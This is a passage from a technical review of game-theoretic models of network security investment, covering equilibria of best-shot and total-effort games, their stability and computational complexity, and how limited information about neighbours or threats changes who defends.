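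More generally, several equilibria can make the players oscillate. *Dynamics at the Boundary of Game Theory and Distributed Computing* (2015) contains a theorem about games in which each player always has a single best response. If such a game has two or more pure equilibria, some timing of moves could keep the players changing their choices forever. The all-or-nothing best-shot game with b = 20 has ten pure equilibria.

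Real firms also seem unlikely to keep switching for long. Each firm's expected cost alternates between 20 and 50, averaging 35 per round. A firm could reduce its average to 20 by protecting in every round. If one firm did so, the other nine would always see a defender and stop protecting for good, leaving the network in one of the equilibria that supposedly do not exist.

In *Blue versus Red*, Fultz and Grossklags (2009) later stated a narrower version of the claim, which is correct. Identical defenders never all choose protection in a best-shot game, so the game has no symmetric pure protection equilibrium, meaning one in which every defender makes the same choice.

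### Unequal players

Grossklags, Christin and Chuang return to the question in *Security and Insurance Management in Networks with Heterogeneous Agents*, also from 2008, where they let costs and losses differ between players. Identical players are a poor model of a network that links businesses, households and mobile phones, though they may be a reasonable model of home users who run the same software and install patches automatically.

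If protection is cheaper than self-insurance for player i, it protects when the highest effort among the others is below

1 − bᵢ/(pᵢLᵢ)

which is one minus its cost ratio. If the others' best effort is above this threshold, the remaining risk is too small to justify paying for full protection. The threshold for each of the ten identical firms is 0.6.

Grossklags and colleagues find an equilibrium for two unequal players in which one protects and the other free rides, which they say is "in contrast to the homogeneous case". However, nothing in the derivation requires the players to differ. If one of two identical firms makes an effort of 1 and the other an effort of 0, the defender faces an effort below its threshold and the free rider faces one above it. Shortly afterwards, Grossklags and colleagues say that identical players did not reach "these Nash equilibria" when they moved simultaneously,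 which is a weaker claim than that no such equilibria exist.

The two papers also treat the same kind of switching differently in the total-effort game. With two players, pL = 50, b = 20 and c = 30, each player's best response is to protect if the other protects and to insure if the other does not. It is therefore an equilibrium for both to protect, and also for both to insure. But if one starts by protecting and the other by insuring, and they move simultaneously, they swap roles every round. The follow-up acknowledges this oscillation but still counts both outcomes as equilibria.

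### Why larger groups may fail to settle

Differences between players affect whether they reach an equilibrium when they all adjust at once. Grossklags and colleagues suppose that each player starts with a random protection level and that all players then respond simultaneously. The players reach an equilibrium with one defender if exactly one of them sees too little protection among the others. The researchers prove that this becomes less likely as the number of players grows.

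Identical firms settle only if exactly one starts above the threshold. That firm sees too little protection among the others and goes up to full effort, while the others see its high starting level and drop to zero. If no firm starts above the threshold, they all protect in the next round. If two or more do, all the firms stop protecting. Either way, they then keep switching endlessly.

If starting levels are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the threshold is 0.6, the chances are:

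| Number of firms | Nobody starts above 0.6 | Exactly one does | Two or more do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36% | 48% | 16% |
| 5 | 8% | 26% | 66% |
| 10 | 0.6% | 4% | 95% |
| 20 | less than 0.01% | 0.05% | more than 99.9% |

The formula in the follow-up gives about 9% instead of 4% for ten firms. It multiplies the players' probabilities as if they were independent, although the players all respond to the same starting levels. The conclusion still holds, because a player can become the only defender only if all N − 1 others start below its threshold, and the chance of that falls much faster than the number of possible defenders rises.

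The result assumes that the players draw their starting levels independently from the same distribution and all respond at the same moment. It also assumes that protection does not become almost free, relative to the loss, for the players who join as the group grows. If it did, their thresholds would approach 1, and the other players would nearly always start below those thresholds.

The most important assumption may be that the distribution of starting levels stays the same as the group grows. In the example, 40% of firms start above 0.6 on average, whether there are two of them or two hundred. Large groups fail because they start with too many defenders, who then all stop at once. Firms that knew the size of the group might start with less protection. If they chose full protection or none with the mixed equilibrium's probabilities, exactly one would protect 39% of the time in a group of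 ten and 37% in a group of a hundred, so the chance of settling immediately would hardly depend on the size of the group.

One firm with much more to lose can also make an equilibrium with one defender much more likely. If one of the ten has an expected loss of 500 instead of 50, its threshold is 0.96, so it will often see too little protection when the other nine are satisfied. If all ten start at 0.8, for example, it protects and the others stop. With evenly spread starting levels, the chance of reaching that equilibrium rises from 4% to about 66%. But in a group of a hundred, the chance is only about 2%, because at least one of the other 99 will probably start above 0.96.

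The difficulty disappears if the firms adjust one at a time, a case Grossklags and colleagues left for future work. Suppose each firm takes one turn and can see the others' current efforts. The first firm to see too little protection defends fully, and every firm after it does nothing. If nobody has defended by the last turn, the last firm does. One round therefore produces exactly one defender, regardless of the number of firms or their starting efforts. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games Using Distributed Computing Theory* (2021) contains a similar result for the neighbour-only version: the players reach an equilibrium within two rounds from any starting point, provided everyone gets a fair turn.

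## Who defends when only neighbours count

When everyone shares one level of protection, a single defender is enough for a group of any size. If a defence protects only the defending node and its neighbours, a large network usually needs several defenders, and their positions matter. The rest of the all-or-nothing game can stay the same. A node that defends pays the cost ratio k, which lies between 0 and 1, and any other node pays nothing if a neighbour defends and 1 if none does.

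### Defenders form a maximal independent set

In a pure equilibrium, two neighbours never both defend, because either could stop and cut its cost from k to 0. Every node that does not defend has a neighbour that does, because otherwise it could cut its cost from 1 to k by defending. The defenders therefore form what graph theorists call a maximal independent set. It is independent because no two nodes in it are neighbours, and maximal because every node outside it has a neighbour inside, so no other node could join. A maximal independent set is not necessarily the largest one possible.

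Conversely, if exactly the nodes in a maximal independent set defend, the result is a pure equilibrium. A defender has no defending neighbour, so stopping would raise its cost from k to 1. Every other node has a defending neighbour, so defending would raise its cost from 0 to k. The pure equilibria of the game are therefore exactly the maximal independent sets of the network.

This argument requires only that k lies between 0 and 1. The equilibria are therefore the same for any cost ratio in that range, even if the ratio differs between nodes. For example, a node with k = 0.9 can defend while a neighbour with k = 0.1 relies on it.

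At least one equilibrium exists if protection runs both ways along every link. Going through the nodes in any order and picking each one that has no neighbour already picked gives an equilibrium in which the picked nodes defend and the rest free ride. A node defends if it is picked first and free rides if one of its neighbours is picked first, so its position in the network doesn't determine whether it defends unless it has no neighbours. If every node is linked to every other, each maximal independent set is a single node, and the equilibria are the same N as in the network-wide game.

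### A star and a ring of six

A star network with one hub and six outer nodes has two equilibria. If the hub defends, all the outer nodes are safe and do nothing. If any outer node defends, the hub is safe and does nothing, which leaves the other five outer nodes without a defending neighbour, so they all defend too. All seven nodes are safe in both cases. At $30,000 per defence, the total cost is $30,000 in the first equilibrium and $180,000 in the second.

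A ring has no hub, but its equilibria can still differ in cost. Number the nodes of a six-node ring from 1 to 6. Each defender must be two or three places from the next one round the ring. One place would make them neighbours, and four would leave a node between them with no defending neighbour. Six places divide into 2 + 2 + 2 or 3 + 3, so there are either three defenders or two. The equilibria with three are {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}, and those with two are {1, 4}, {2, 5} and {3, 6}.

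### When neighbours' efforts add up

Bramoullé and Kranton (2007), in *Public goods in networks*, studied a game in which each node chooses any amount of effort and benefits from the sum of its own effort and its neighbours'. This is the sum version of the total-effort rule, applied to each neighbourhood separately. As in Varian's model, a node adds whatever effort is still needed to bring the total up to its target. All nodes here have the same costs and benefits, and therefore the same target. If we measure effort as a fraction of this target, a full defence is 1.

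Suppose the nodes in a maximal independent set, the defenders, each supply 1 and all other nodes supply 0. A defender's neighbours supply nothing, so it has to supply the full 1. Every other node has at least one neighbour supplying 1, so it has no need to supply any itself. This is an equilibrium, and any equilibrium in which every node supplies either 0 or 1 has this form. These equilibria are called specialised, and they have the same defenders as the equilibria of the best-shot game.

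But the protection they give can differ greatly. With Varian's example function and a value of 10, a full defence is an effort of 2.30 and leaves a 10% chance of failure. If all six outer nodes of the star defend, the hub's total under the total-effort rule is 13.8 and its chance of failure is one in a million, compared with 10% under the best-shot rule.

Total effort also allows distributed equilibria, in which some nodes supply part of the full amount. On a ring of four, each node can supply one third and receive two thirds from its neighbours, which exactly meets its target. The ring has two other equilibria, in which one pair of opposite nodes supplies 1 each and the other pair supplies nothing.

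The equilibrium in thirds fails under the best-shot rule because, as in the network-wide game, partial effort is never worthwhile if each unit costs the same. A node whose neighbours each supply one third expects to lose 0.67 if it does nothing. Every node on the ring would therefore rather defend fully if k = 0.6 and stop defending if k = 0.8.

Some networks have no distributed equilibria even under the total-effort rule. In the star, if the hub supplies x, each of the six outer nodes supplies the missing 1 − x. When x is strictly between 0 and 1, their combined 6(1 − x) is more than the 1 − x the hub needs from them, so the hub would reduce its own effort. In equilibrium the hub therefore supplies either 1 or 0. Bramoullé and Kranton found that specialisation is the only outcome in many networks.

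### Which equilibria survive small changes

Suppose the hub of a star with six outer nodes is the only defender and cuts its effort from 1 to 0.99. Under the total-effort rule, each outer node makes up the missing 0.01. The hub now receives 0.06 from its neighbours, so it cuts its own effort to 0.94. The outer nodes respond by supplying 0.06 each, or 0.36 in total, and the hub cuts its effort to 0.64. When the outer nodes raise theirs to 0.36, the hub receives more than it needs and stops defending, so the network ends up with six defenders instead of one.

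The equilibrium with six defenders, by contrast, recovers from a small cut in effort. If one outer node cuts its effort to 0.99, the hub still receives 5.99 from its neighbours and has no reason to add its own. The outer node gets no protection from anyone else, so it goes back to 1.

An equilibrium is stable if the players return to it after any small enough change. Bramoullé and Kranton showed that this requires a specialised equilibrium in which every free rider has at least two defending neighbours. With two, a free rider has more protection than it needs, so it doesn't respond to a small cut in their effort. The distributed equilibrium on the ring of four is unstable because small changes grow. If two opposite nodes each supply 0.01 more, the other two each cut their effort by 0.02, and the first two must then raise theirs by 0.04. Kundu and Pandey (2021) extended the model to several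 public goods and again found that only specialised equilibria can be stable.

On the ring of six, the equilibria with three defenders are stable because every free rider has two defending neighbours, while those with two defenders are unstable because each free rider has only one. In both the star and this ring, the stable equilibria under the total-effort rule are the ones with more defenders.

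The best-shot rule has no such bias. With k = 0.6, an outer node of the star starts to defend only if the hub's effort falls below 0.4. After a smaller cut, the outer nodes still do nothing and the hub returns to full effort. Every specialised equilibrium recovers from small changes in effort in the same way, so testing for stability against such changes does not rule out any of them.

This affects the case for studying the all-or-nothing game. Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009) argue in *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets* that considering only full effort and no effort is enough, because only specialised equilibria are stable in Bramoullé and Kranton's model. But many specialised equilibria of that model are unstable too, including the one in which the hub defends alone. The restriction is easier to justify if the best-shot rule fits the network.

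### When total effort has only one equilibrium

*Strategic Interaction and Networks* (Bramoullé, Kranton and D'Amours, working paper 2011, final version 2014) counts a neighbour's effort as only a fraction δ of a node's own. On the ring of four, if two opposite nodes each supply 0.01 more, each of the other two gains 2δ times 0.01 and cuts its effort by that much. The first two then raise theirs by 2δ times that cut, and so on. If δ is below one half, the changes die out and the ring has one equilibrium, in which every node supplies 1/(1 + 2δ). If δ is above one half, the changes grow, and the two specialised equilibria exist as well.

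The 2 in this calculation comes from the lowest eigenvalue of the network. If replacing each node's change with the sum of its neighbours' changes multiplies the whole pattern of changes by a single factor, that factor is an eigenvalue. On the ring of four, the pattern +1, −1, +1, −1 becomes −2, +2, −2, +2, so its eigenvalue is −2, the lowest for this network. Bramoullé and colleagues proved that a network has only one equilibrium if the absolute value of its lowest eigenvalue is less than 1/δ. For the star with six outer nodes, the lowest eigenvalue is −√6, or about −2.45, so the equilibrium is unique if δ is below about 0.41.

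Whether the equilibrium in which everybody contributes is stable depends on how the links are arranged as well as how many there are. Bramoullé and Kranton (2015), in *Games Played on Networks*, compare two networks, each with six nodes and three links per node. In the first, the nodes form two groups of three, and each node is linked to all three nodes in the other group and none in its own. The lowest eigenvalue is −3, and the equilibrium is stable only up to δ = 1/3. The second is a prism, made of two triangles with matching corners linked. Its lowest eigenvalue is −2, and the equilibrium is stable up to δ = 1/2. In the first network, any change passes back and forth between the groups, whereas in the prism some of a node's neighbours are linked to each other, so they share the adjustment and dampen it.

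In *Provision of Public Goods on Networks*, Naghizadeh and Liu give a condition that also covers links that run one way or differ in strength. It uses a matrix with one row and one column per node. The diagonal entries are 1, and each other entry is the weight that the row's node places on the column node's effort. The equilibrium is guaranteed to be unique, whatever the costs and benefits, if and only if this matrix is a P-matrix, which means that the determinant is positive for the whole matrix and for every smaller matrix left after deleting some nodes' rows and columns.

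For two nodes, the condition is that the product of the two weights is less than 1. If each counts the other's effort at one half, the only equilibrium is for both to supply two thirds. If each counts the other's effort double, there are three equilibria: either node can supply 1 while the other supplies nothing, or both can supply one third. If only one of them benefits from the other, the product is zero and the equilibrium is unique, however large the benefit. For networks with links of equal strength in both directions, Naghizadeh and Liu showed that the eigenvalue condition is necessary as well as sufficient.

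### Who moves first

The best-shot game always has several pure equilibria on a connected network of two or more nodes, so the game alone doesn't determine which one the players reach. Players who take turns settle on one within two rounds. *Classifying Convergence Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Graphical Games* (Hirvonen, Schmid and colleagues, 2021) considers rounds in which every node moves exactly once, in any order, and makes its best response to its neighbours' current choices. Nodes need to see only those choices.

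The proof shows that the defenders form a maximal independent set after two rounds. After the first round, no two neighbours both defend, because whichever moved later would have seen the other defending and chosen not to. In the second round, no defender stops, because none of its neighbours defends, and any node that still has no defending neighbour starts to defend when its turn comes.

The order of moves determines which set defends. Suppose nobody in the star defends at first and the nodes move in random order. If the hub moves first, it defends and nobody else has to. If an outer node moves first, the hub never defends and all six outer nodes do. The hub moves first only one time in seven, so the network usually ends up in the equilibrium with six defenders instead of one.

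On the ring of six, suppose node 1 moves first and defends. Its neighbours, 2 and 6, will do nothing. If node 4 moves before nodes 3 and 5, the ring ends up with two defenders; otherwise it ends up with three. The chance of three defenders is therefore two in three, although only two of the five equilibria have that many.

In large networks, players who adjust quickly may reach neither the best nor the worst equilibrium. Hirvonen and colleagues study networks in which every node has d neighbours, the best equilibrium has 1 in d + 1 nodes defending, and the worst has half of them defending. They prove that if the players start at random, the average share of defenders they reach in a small number of rounds lies roughly between (ln d)/d and 2(ln d)/d. With 100 neighbours each, the range is about 5% to 9%, compared with 1% in the best equilibrium and 50% in the worst. The proof compares these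 networks with others that have no especially good or bad equilibria but look the same within a short distance of any node.

### Random mistakes

Another way to choose among equilibria is to suppose that players occasionally make mistakes and to find the equilibria where the network spends almost all its time as mistakes become very rare. Game theorists call these equilibria stochastically stable. Boncinelli and Pin (2012) found that in the best-shot game on networks, which equilibria are stochastically stable depends on the kind of mistake players can make. If the only possible mistake is for a defender to stop defending, only the equilibria with the most defenders are stochastically stable.

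The star shows why. If the hub is the only defender and forgets to renew its security contract, an outer node may notice before the hub does and start to defend. The hub then has no reason to resume, so the other outer nodes have to defend as well. One mistake can take the network from one defender to six. For it to go back, all six outer nodes would have to lapse at about the same time. If each defender independently has a 1% chance of lapsing in any period, the chance that all six lapse together is one in a trillion.

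If free riders instead sometimes start to defend by mistake, a series of these mistakes can lead from any equilibrium to any other, provided the players respond to each one before the next occurs. Dall'Asta and colleagues prove this in *Optimal equilibria of the best shot game*. In the star, a mistaken defence by the hub can let all the outer nodes stop, and one by an outer node can let the hub stop. Each step takes only one mistake in either direction, so allowing for these mistakes rules out no equilibrium. A lapsed contract seems a more likely error than an accidental purchase, which suggests that real networks would drift towards too many defenders.

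### Finding the fewest defenders

A planner who could choose the equilibrium would normally want the one with the fewest defenders, since every node is safe in all of them. Finding it is NP-hard, so no known method is guaranteed to find it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the number of nodes. Some networks also have too many equilibria to list. For example, a network of 60 nodes made up of 20 separate triangles has 3²⁰ equilibria, or about 3.5 billion, because each triangle needs one defender, which can be any of its three nodes. According to *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, no network of 60 nodes has more.

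Even small networks can have many equilibria. In their later paper, Dall'Asta and colleagues checked all of the roughly one million combinations of choices in each of two 20-node networks. Every node in the first network had four links. Nodes in the second also averaged four links, but a few had many more than the rest.

| Number of defenders | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
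| Equilibria with four links per node | 2 | 25 | 58 | 42 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Equilibria with hubs | 2 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 6 | 9 | 13 | 4 | 1 |

The second network has an equilibrium with only four defenders, in which a node with ten links free rides and two of the defenders have three links each. A strategy of making the hubs defend could miss this equilibrium.

Dall'Asta and colleagues propose a method for a planner who does not know the network and can see only who is defending. Starting from an equilibrium, the planner picks a free rider at random and pays it to defend. Its defending neighbours then stop, and some of the nodes that relied on them may have to start. The network always settles into a new equilibrium, and nothing changes more than two links away from the chosen node. The planner can then stop paying, because the chosen node has no defending neighbour and is better off defending.

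If the new equilibrium has fewer defenders, the planner keeps it. If it has m more defenders, the planner keeps it with probability t^(−εm), where t is the number of steps so far and ε is a constant, and otherwise reverses the change. Accepting some changes that add defenders early in the process helps the network escape an equilibrium that no single change can improve. Computer scientists call this simulated annealing, after the slow cooling of metals.

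If ε is small enough, the method is certain to find the fewest defenders in the limit of infinite time. Dall'Asta and colleagues give a bound for ε of 1 divided by the product of the number of equilibria and the gap between the most and the fewest defenders. For the network with four links per node, that is 1/(128 × 4), or 1/512. After a million steps at that value, the planner would still accept 97% of changes that add one defender. The acceptance rate would fall to one half only after 2⁵¹² steps, a number with 155 digits.

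In practice, a planner would have to use a larger ε and give up the guarantee. Dall'Asta and colleagues tried values from 10 to 1,000 times the bound on 50 networks of each type. When every node had four links, at least half of the runs found the fewest defenders possible, even at the highest value. Networks with hubs did worse, though they had fewer traps, which are equilibria that have too many defenders but that no single change can improve. Traps made up 6% of the equilibria in networks with hubs and 28% in the others. But the traps in networks with hubs could have far more defenders than necessary, while those in the other networks were close to the best.

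A planner who knows the whole network can do better. *Solving Graph-based Public Good Games with Tree Search and Imitation Learning* (Darvariu, Hailes and Musolesi, 2021) describes a program that builds a maximal independent set one node at a time. At each step, the program adds a node from outside the set that has no neighbour in it. When no such node is left, the set is an equilibrium. The program chooses each node using Monte Carlo tree search, which tries many ways of completing the set and favours the choices that have given the best results so far. Darvariu and colleagues also trained a neural network to imitate these choices.

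They tested the methods on networks of 15 to 100 nodes and reported the average payoff. When every node has k = 0.5, the average payoff is 1 minus half the share of nodes that defend, so their results convert into shares of defenders:

| Method | Networks with hubs | Links placed at random | Rings with a few rewired links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes take turns | 62% | 27% | 44% |
| Choose the best-connected nodes first | 44% | 22% | 44% |
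| Simulated annealing | 41% | 19% | 37% |
| Tree search | 41% | 18% | 35% |
| Neural network | 41% | 18% | 34% |

In networks with hubs, the planner could save about a third of the defences that nodes would buy on their own, but most of that saving came from choosing the best-connected nodes to defend. That strategy hardly helped on the rings, where nearly all nodes have the same number of links. Tree search and the neural network came close to the best possible result there. On an unmodified ring, each defender protects itself and its two neighbours, so at least a third of the nodes must defend.

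Tree search had a larger advantage when costs differed. With cost ratios drawn at random between 0 and 1, it reached an average payoff of 0.88 on the rings, compared with 0.82 for simulated annealing and 0.78 for nodes taking turns. Simulated annealing counts defenders without regard to their individual costs, and players who take turns have no reason to leave defence to a neighbour with a lower cost. On the largest networks, the neural network was about a thousand times faster than tree search and did almost as well. Neither method gives the planner a way to get the nodes to accept the chosen equilibrium, a problem Darvariu and colleagues leave open.

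### Equilibria in which nodes randomise

Darvariu and colleagues consider only pure equilibria because they mistakenly believe the game has no mixed ones, though this does not affect their comparison of methods. They cite Bramoullé and Kranton's 2007 paper, where effort is divisible and has diminishing returns. Naghizadeh and Liu explain that in games of that kind, a player who randomises between two levels of effort would do better by supplying the average for certain. This reasoning does not apply to the all-or-nothing game, because a player cannot supply an average level of effort.

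A node randomises only if the chance that all its neighbours stay undefended equals k (Do Dinh and Hollender, 2024, *Tight Inapproximability of Nash Equilibria in Public Goods Games*). This condition is the same as in the network-wide game, except that only neighbours count.

On any ring, each node has two neighbours, so there is an equilibrium in which each stays undefended with probability √k. With k = 0.6, each node defends about 23% of the time. A node is unprotected if it and both neighbours stay undefended, which happens 46% of the time.

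In the star, an outer node depends only on the hub, so the hub must stay undefended with probability 0.6. The hub depends on all six outer nodes, so the chance that all six stay undefended must be 0.6, which means each defends about 8% of the time. The hub is then unprotected 36% of the time and each outer node 55% of the time. Every node's expected cost is 0.6, the same as if it always defended. In either pure equilibrium, no node has a higher cost than that, and at least one has no cost.

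### When protection runs one way

Protection is not always mutual. A firm that runs its supplier's software benefits if the supplier defends itself, but the supplier may gain nothing from the firm's defence. Such a network may have no pure equilibrium. Papadimitriou and Peng (2021), in *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks*, give the example of a ring with an odd number of nodes. Suppose A's defence protects B, B's protects C, and C's protects A. If A defends, B does nothing, so C has to defend, but then A should stop. If A does not defend, B has to, so C does nothing, and then A should start.

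The same three firms have exactly one equilibrium under the total-effort rule, in which each supplies half of the full amount. Under the best-shot rule, they have an equilibrium only if they randomise. Each firm depends on one other, so each stays undefended with probability k. With k = 0.6, there is a 36% chance that neither a firm nor the one it depends on defends, which leaves the firm unprotected.

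*Public Goods Provision in Directed Networks* (2025) describes the specialised equilibria of one-way networks in terms of kernels. A kernel is a set of nodes in which no node depends on another in the set, while every node outside it depends on at least one node inside. If protection never runs in a circle, there is exactly one kernel, so a node's position determines whether it defends, unlike in networks where protection runs both ways. The kernel is also easy to find. Nodes that depend on nobody have to defend, and any node that depends on one of them can free ride. Once both groups are set aside, the same reasoning applies to the remaining nodes, and so on until none are left.

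Deciding whether a one-way network has a pure equilibrium is much harder when the network contains circles. Papadimitriou and Peng proved that the problem is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a network that has a pure equilibrium only if the puzzle has a solution. They also showed that the problem is manageable if the network is similar enough to a tree.

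Two-way networks are easy under the best-shot rule, but not under every rule for when a node should defend. *Public Goods Games in Directed Networks with Constraints on Sharing* reports that Gilboa and Nisan (2022) found a simple rule for which it is NP-complete to decide whether a two-way network has a pure equilibrium other than the trivial one. Later work extended this result to rules under which a node can become less willing to defend and then more willing, or the reverse, as more of its neighbours defend. Under the best-shot rule, additional defending neighbours never make a node more willing to defend.

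A mixed equilibrium always exists, even in one-way networks, but Papadimitriou and Peng proved that finding one is PPAD-hard. PPAD is a class of problems that always have a solution, but for which no fast general method of finding one is known. It includes the problem of finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game.

It might be enough to find an approximate equilibrium, in which each node's choice may be worse than its best option by up to a fixed margin. Two are trivial. If everyone defends, no node could gain more than k by switching, and if nobody defends, no node could gain more than 1 − k. Do Dinh and Hollender proved that finding anything better than the closer of these two is PPAD-hard if every option a node sometimes chooses must be within the margin. With k = 0.5, for example, guaranteeing any margin below 0.5 is hard. They asked whether better results were possible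 when each node depends on only a few others.

*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* (Kanellopoulos and Melissourgos, October 2026) shows that a fast method can guarantee a margin of about 0.12 when each node depends on at most two others and k = 0.5. A node defends if it depends on nobody, or only on nodes that are certain not to defend. It does not defend if it depends on a node that is certain to. When these rules settle no more nodes, each remaining node defends with probability 0.38. Each of these depends on one or two other undecided nodes, so the chance that none of them defends is either 0.62 or 0.62² ≈ 0.38. Both are within 0.12 of 0.5, the chance at which the node would be willing to randomise.

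The results improve further if the margin applies to a node's average cost instead of to each choice it sometimes makes. The undecided nodes then defend with probability 1 − √k, and no node could save more than k(1 − √k) by changing its choice, however many others it depends on. For firms with k = 0.6 and an expected loss of $50,000, each undecided firm would defend about 23% of the time, and no firm could cut its expected cost by more than about $6,800.

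## What defenders know about the network and the threat

In the equilibria of the previous section, each node responds to what its neighbours actually do. A real firm may know how many partners it exchanges data with, but not how many those partners have. Galeotti and colleagues study the best-shot game when nodes have only this limited knowledge. Most of the equilibria then disappear, and a node's number of links helps predict whether it defends.

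### When a node knows only its own degree

Each node knows its degree d (its number of neighbours) and how common each degree is among neighbours in general, but not the degrees of its own neighbours. In the simplest case, neighbours' degrees are independent of one another and of the node's own degree, which is roughly true of a very large network with links placed at random. Galeotti and colleagues look for symmetric equilibria, in which all nodes of the same degree behave alike.

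Suppose a random neighbour defends with probability q. A node that does not defend is unprotected only if none of its d neighbours defends, which has probability (1 − q)^d. Measured in units of the expected loss, its expected cost is therefore (1 − q)^d, compared with k if it defends. It defends when

(1 − q)^d ≥ k

The left side shrinks as d rises, so there is a threshold number of links. Nodes with fewer links than the threshold defend, nodes with more links free-ride, and nodes exactly at the threshold may randomise.

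For example, let k = 0.2, and suppose a neighbour is equally likely to have two links or six. If the two-link nodes defend and the six-link nodes do not, q is 0.5:

| Degree | Expected cost of defending | Expected cost of not defending | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.5² = 0.25 | Defend |
| 6 | 0.2 | 0.5⁶ ≈ 0.016 | Free ride |

No other symmetric equilibrium exists. Six-link nodes would be willing to defend only if q were below about 0.24, but then all the two-link nodes would defend, which would push q to at least 0.5.

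Only a quarter of the nodes have six links, but they make up half of all neighbours because each is a neighbour to three times as many nodes as a two-link node is. The two-link nodes, which are the other three quarters of the network, all defend. Much of this spending is duplicated, since a defender has at least one defending neighbour 75% of the time, yet 1.6% of the six-link nodes have no protection. Neither the duplication nor the lack of protection could happen in a pure equilibrium with full knowledge of the network.

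If only one node could learn its neighbours' degrees and the expected loss were $50,000, the information would be worth $7,500 to a two-link node and $625 to a six-link node. Three times in four, the two-link node would find that a neighbour defends and save the cost of defending, which is 0.2 of the expected loss. The six-link node would change its choice only if all six neighbours also had six links, which happens one time in 64. If every node had the information, though, two neighbours with two links each might both stop defending, and the nodes would again have to work out who should defend.

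Galeotti and colleagues point out that limited information also removes one of the two equilibria of a star network. The hub no longer defends, because a node with many links expects another node to protect it. This leaves the expensive equilibrium, in which every outer node pays for protection.

Another example shows what happens when nodes have more links. Let k = 25/64, or about 0.39. If neighbours are equally likely to have one link or two, the one-link nodes defend and the two-link nodes free ride, so q, the probability that a neighbour defends, is 1/2. Now suppose neighbours are equally likely to have two links or three. The three-link nodes free ride, and the two-link nodes defend with probability 3/4. This makes q = 3/8, so a two-link node that does not defend is unprotected with probability (5/8)² = 25/64, which equals k.

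The expected cost for a node with two links rises from 0.25 to 0.39 in the denser network, because its neighbours have more links and are less likely to defend. The average cost across all nodes falls only slightly, from 0.34 to 0.33, even though the average number of links rises from 1.3 to 2.4.

### Pal and Hui's security version

Pal and Hui apply the same kind of game to Internet users who buy security tools. In their sum version, a user with d neighbours has the payoff

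f(x + λ(x₁ + … + x_d)) − c(x)

where x is the user's own investment, x₁ to x_d are the neighbours' investments and c(x) is the cost. The function f turns the total into security, and λ sets how much a neighbour's investment counts compared with the user's own.

To get the best-shot version, Pal and Hui allow only investments of 0 or 1. They set f to 0 if the total is 0, and to 1 if the total is 1 or more. This requires λ to be at least 1, because otherwise one investing neighbour would not bring the total to 1. The payoffs are then the same as in the game of Galeotti and colleagues.

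Their main finding, that better-connected users invest less and earn more, holds in the example with k = 0.2. When degrees are independent, better-connected users earn more because a user with an extra neighbour can copy the choice of a user without one, and the extra neighbour can only add protection.

Pal and Hui say in their abstract that the finding holds "irrespective of the nature of node degree correlations". But their lemmas showing that investment falls with degree assume that neighbours' degrees are either independent or negatively correlated, which means that well-connected nodes tend to have poorly connected neighbours. Galeotti and colleagues impose the same conditions.

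These conditions matter because positive correlation can reverse the pattern. Suppose the network with two-link and six-link nodes also has a separate community in which 10% of neighbours have eight links and 90% have 50, with k still at 0.2. In the new community, the eight-link nodes defend because they would otherwise be unprotected with probability 0.9⁸ ≈ 0.43. The 50-link nodes free ride because their risk is only 0.9⁵⁰ ≈ 0.005. An eight-link node therefore pays 0.2, while a six-link node in the other community pays nothing and has an expected loss of 0.016.

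Galeotti and colleagues prove that when the degrees of linked nodes are independent, investment never rises with degree in any symmetric equilibrium. When those degrees are negatively correlated, at least one equilibrium must have this property, but others may not. Suppose two-link nodes are linked only to six-link nodes, and vice versa. In one equilibrium, all the two-link nodes defend, as Pal and Hui would predict. In another, all the six-link nodes defend, so the better-connected nodes invest more and do worse.

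Pal and Hui's lemma for independent degrees has this result backwards. In the printed version, investment increases with degree under strategic substitutes and decreases under strategic complements, where a player gains more from investing when others invest. This is probably a slip, since it contradicts their abstract. They omit their proofs for lack of space, but Galeotti and colleagues prove the corresponding results.

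In the sum version, the finding also depends on f having diminishing returns, as in Varian's model. Pal and Hui require only that f never falls as the total rises. If f has increasing returns, investments are strategic complements, and better-connected users invest more when degrees are independent.

Both papers cite measurements by the physicist Mark Newman, who found negative degree correlation among Internet routers and positive correlation in social networks such as those of scientific co-authors. The finding may therefore fit a network of routers better than a group of colleagues who exchange files.

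### The price of not knowing the threat

A defender may also be unsure how much danger the others face, and therefore whether they will defend. *The Price of Uncertainty in Security Games* (Grossklags, Johnson and Christin, 2009) studies this problem in the network-wide game. Each player has its own chance of attack, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and a successful attack costs L. Players can protect themselves fully, insure themselves fully, or do nothing.

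All but one of the players are naive. They compare the cost of protection with their own expected loss and ignore everyone else. The remaining player is an expert who understands how the players' efforts combine. The price of uncertainty is how much worse the expert does on average when it knows only its own chance of being attacked rather than everyone's.

Suppose L is $100,000, protection costs $30,000 and self-insurance costs $40,000. A naive player protects if its chance of being attacked is at least 30%, which is true 70% of the time.

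Under the best-shot rule with two players, an expert who lacks information never protects. Even if an attack on it were certain, its expected loss would be only $30,000, because the naive player fails to protect just 30% of the time. With full information, the expert can step in when the naive player does not protect and its own risk is high enough. In a network of N players, all N − 1 naive players must fail to protect before the information is of any use. If r is the cost of protection divided by L, the price of uncertainty is

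L · r^(N−1) · (1 − r)²/2

Under the average version of the total-effort rule, information about the others has no value unless players can insure. As in the earlier games, protection reduces the expert's own expected loss by the same amount whatever the others do. The value of self-insurance, however, depends on how much risk the others leave. At the prices above, the two rules give:

| | Two players | Ten players |
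|---|---|---|
| Best shot | $7,350 | $0.48 |
| Total effort (average version) | about $3,400 | about $600 |

With ten players under the best-shot rule, at least one of the nine naive players almost certainly protects, so the expert has little to learn. Under the total-effort rule, the number who protect still varies, and the expert would like to insure when few do.

Grossklags and colleagues look for the prices at which information is most valuable. Under the best-shot rule, this happens when r = (N − 1)/(N + 1). The price of uncertainty is then 7.4% of the loss with two players, 1.1% with five and 0.3% with ten. They report that the price of uncertainty never exceeds 20% of the loss under any of the three rules.

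They also conclude that information matters less as a network grows. Their results for the weakest-link rule don't fully support this, because the price in dollars stays roughly constant as players join.

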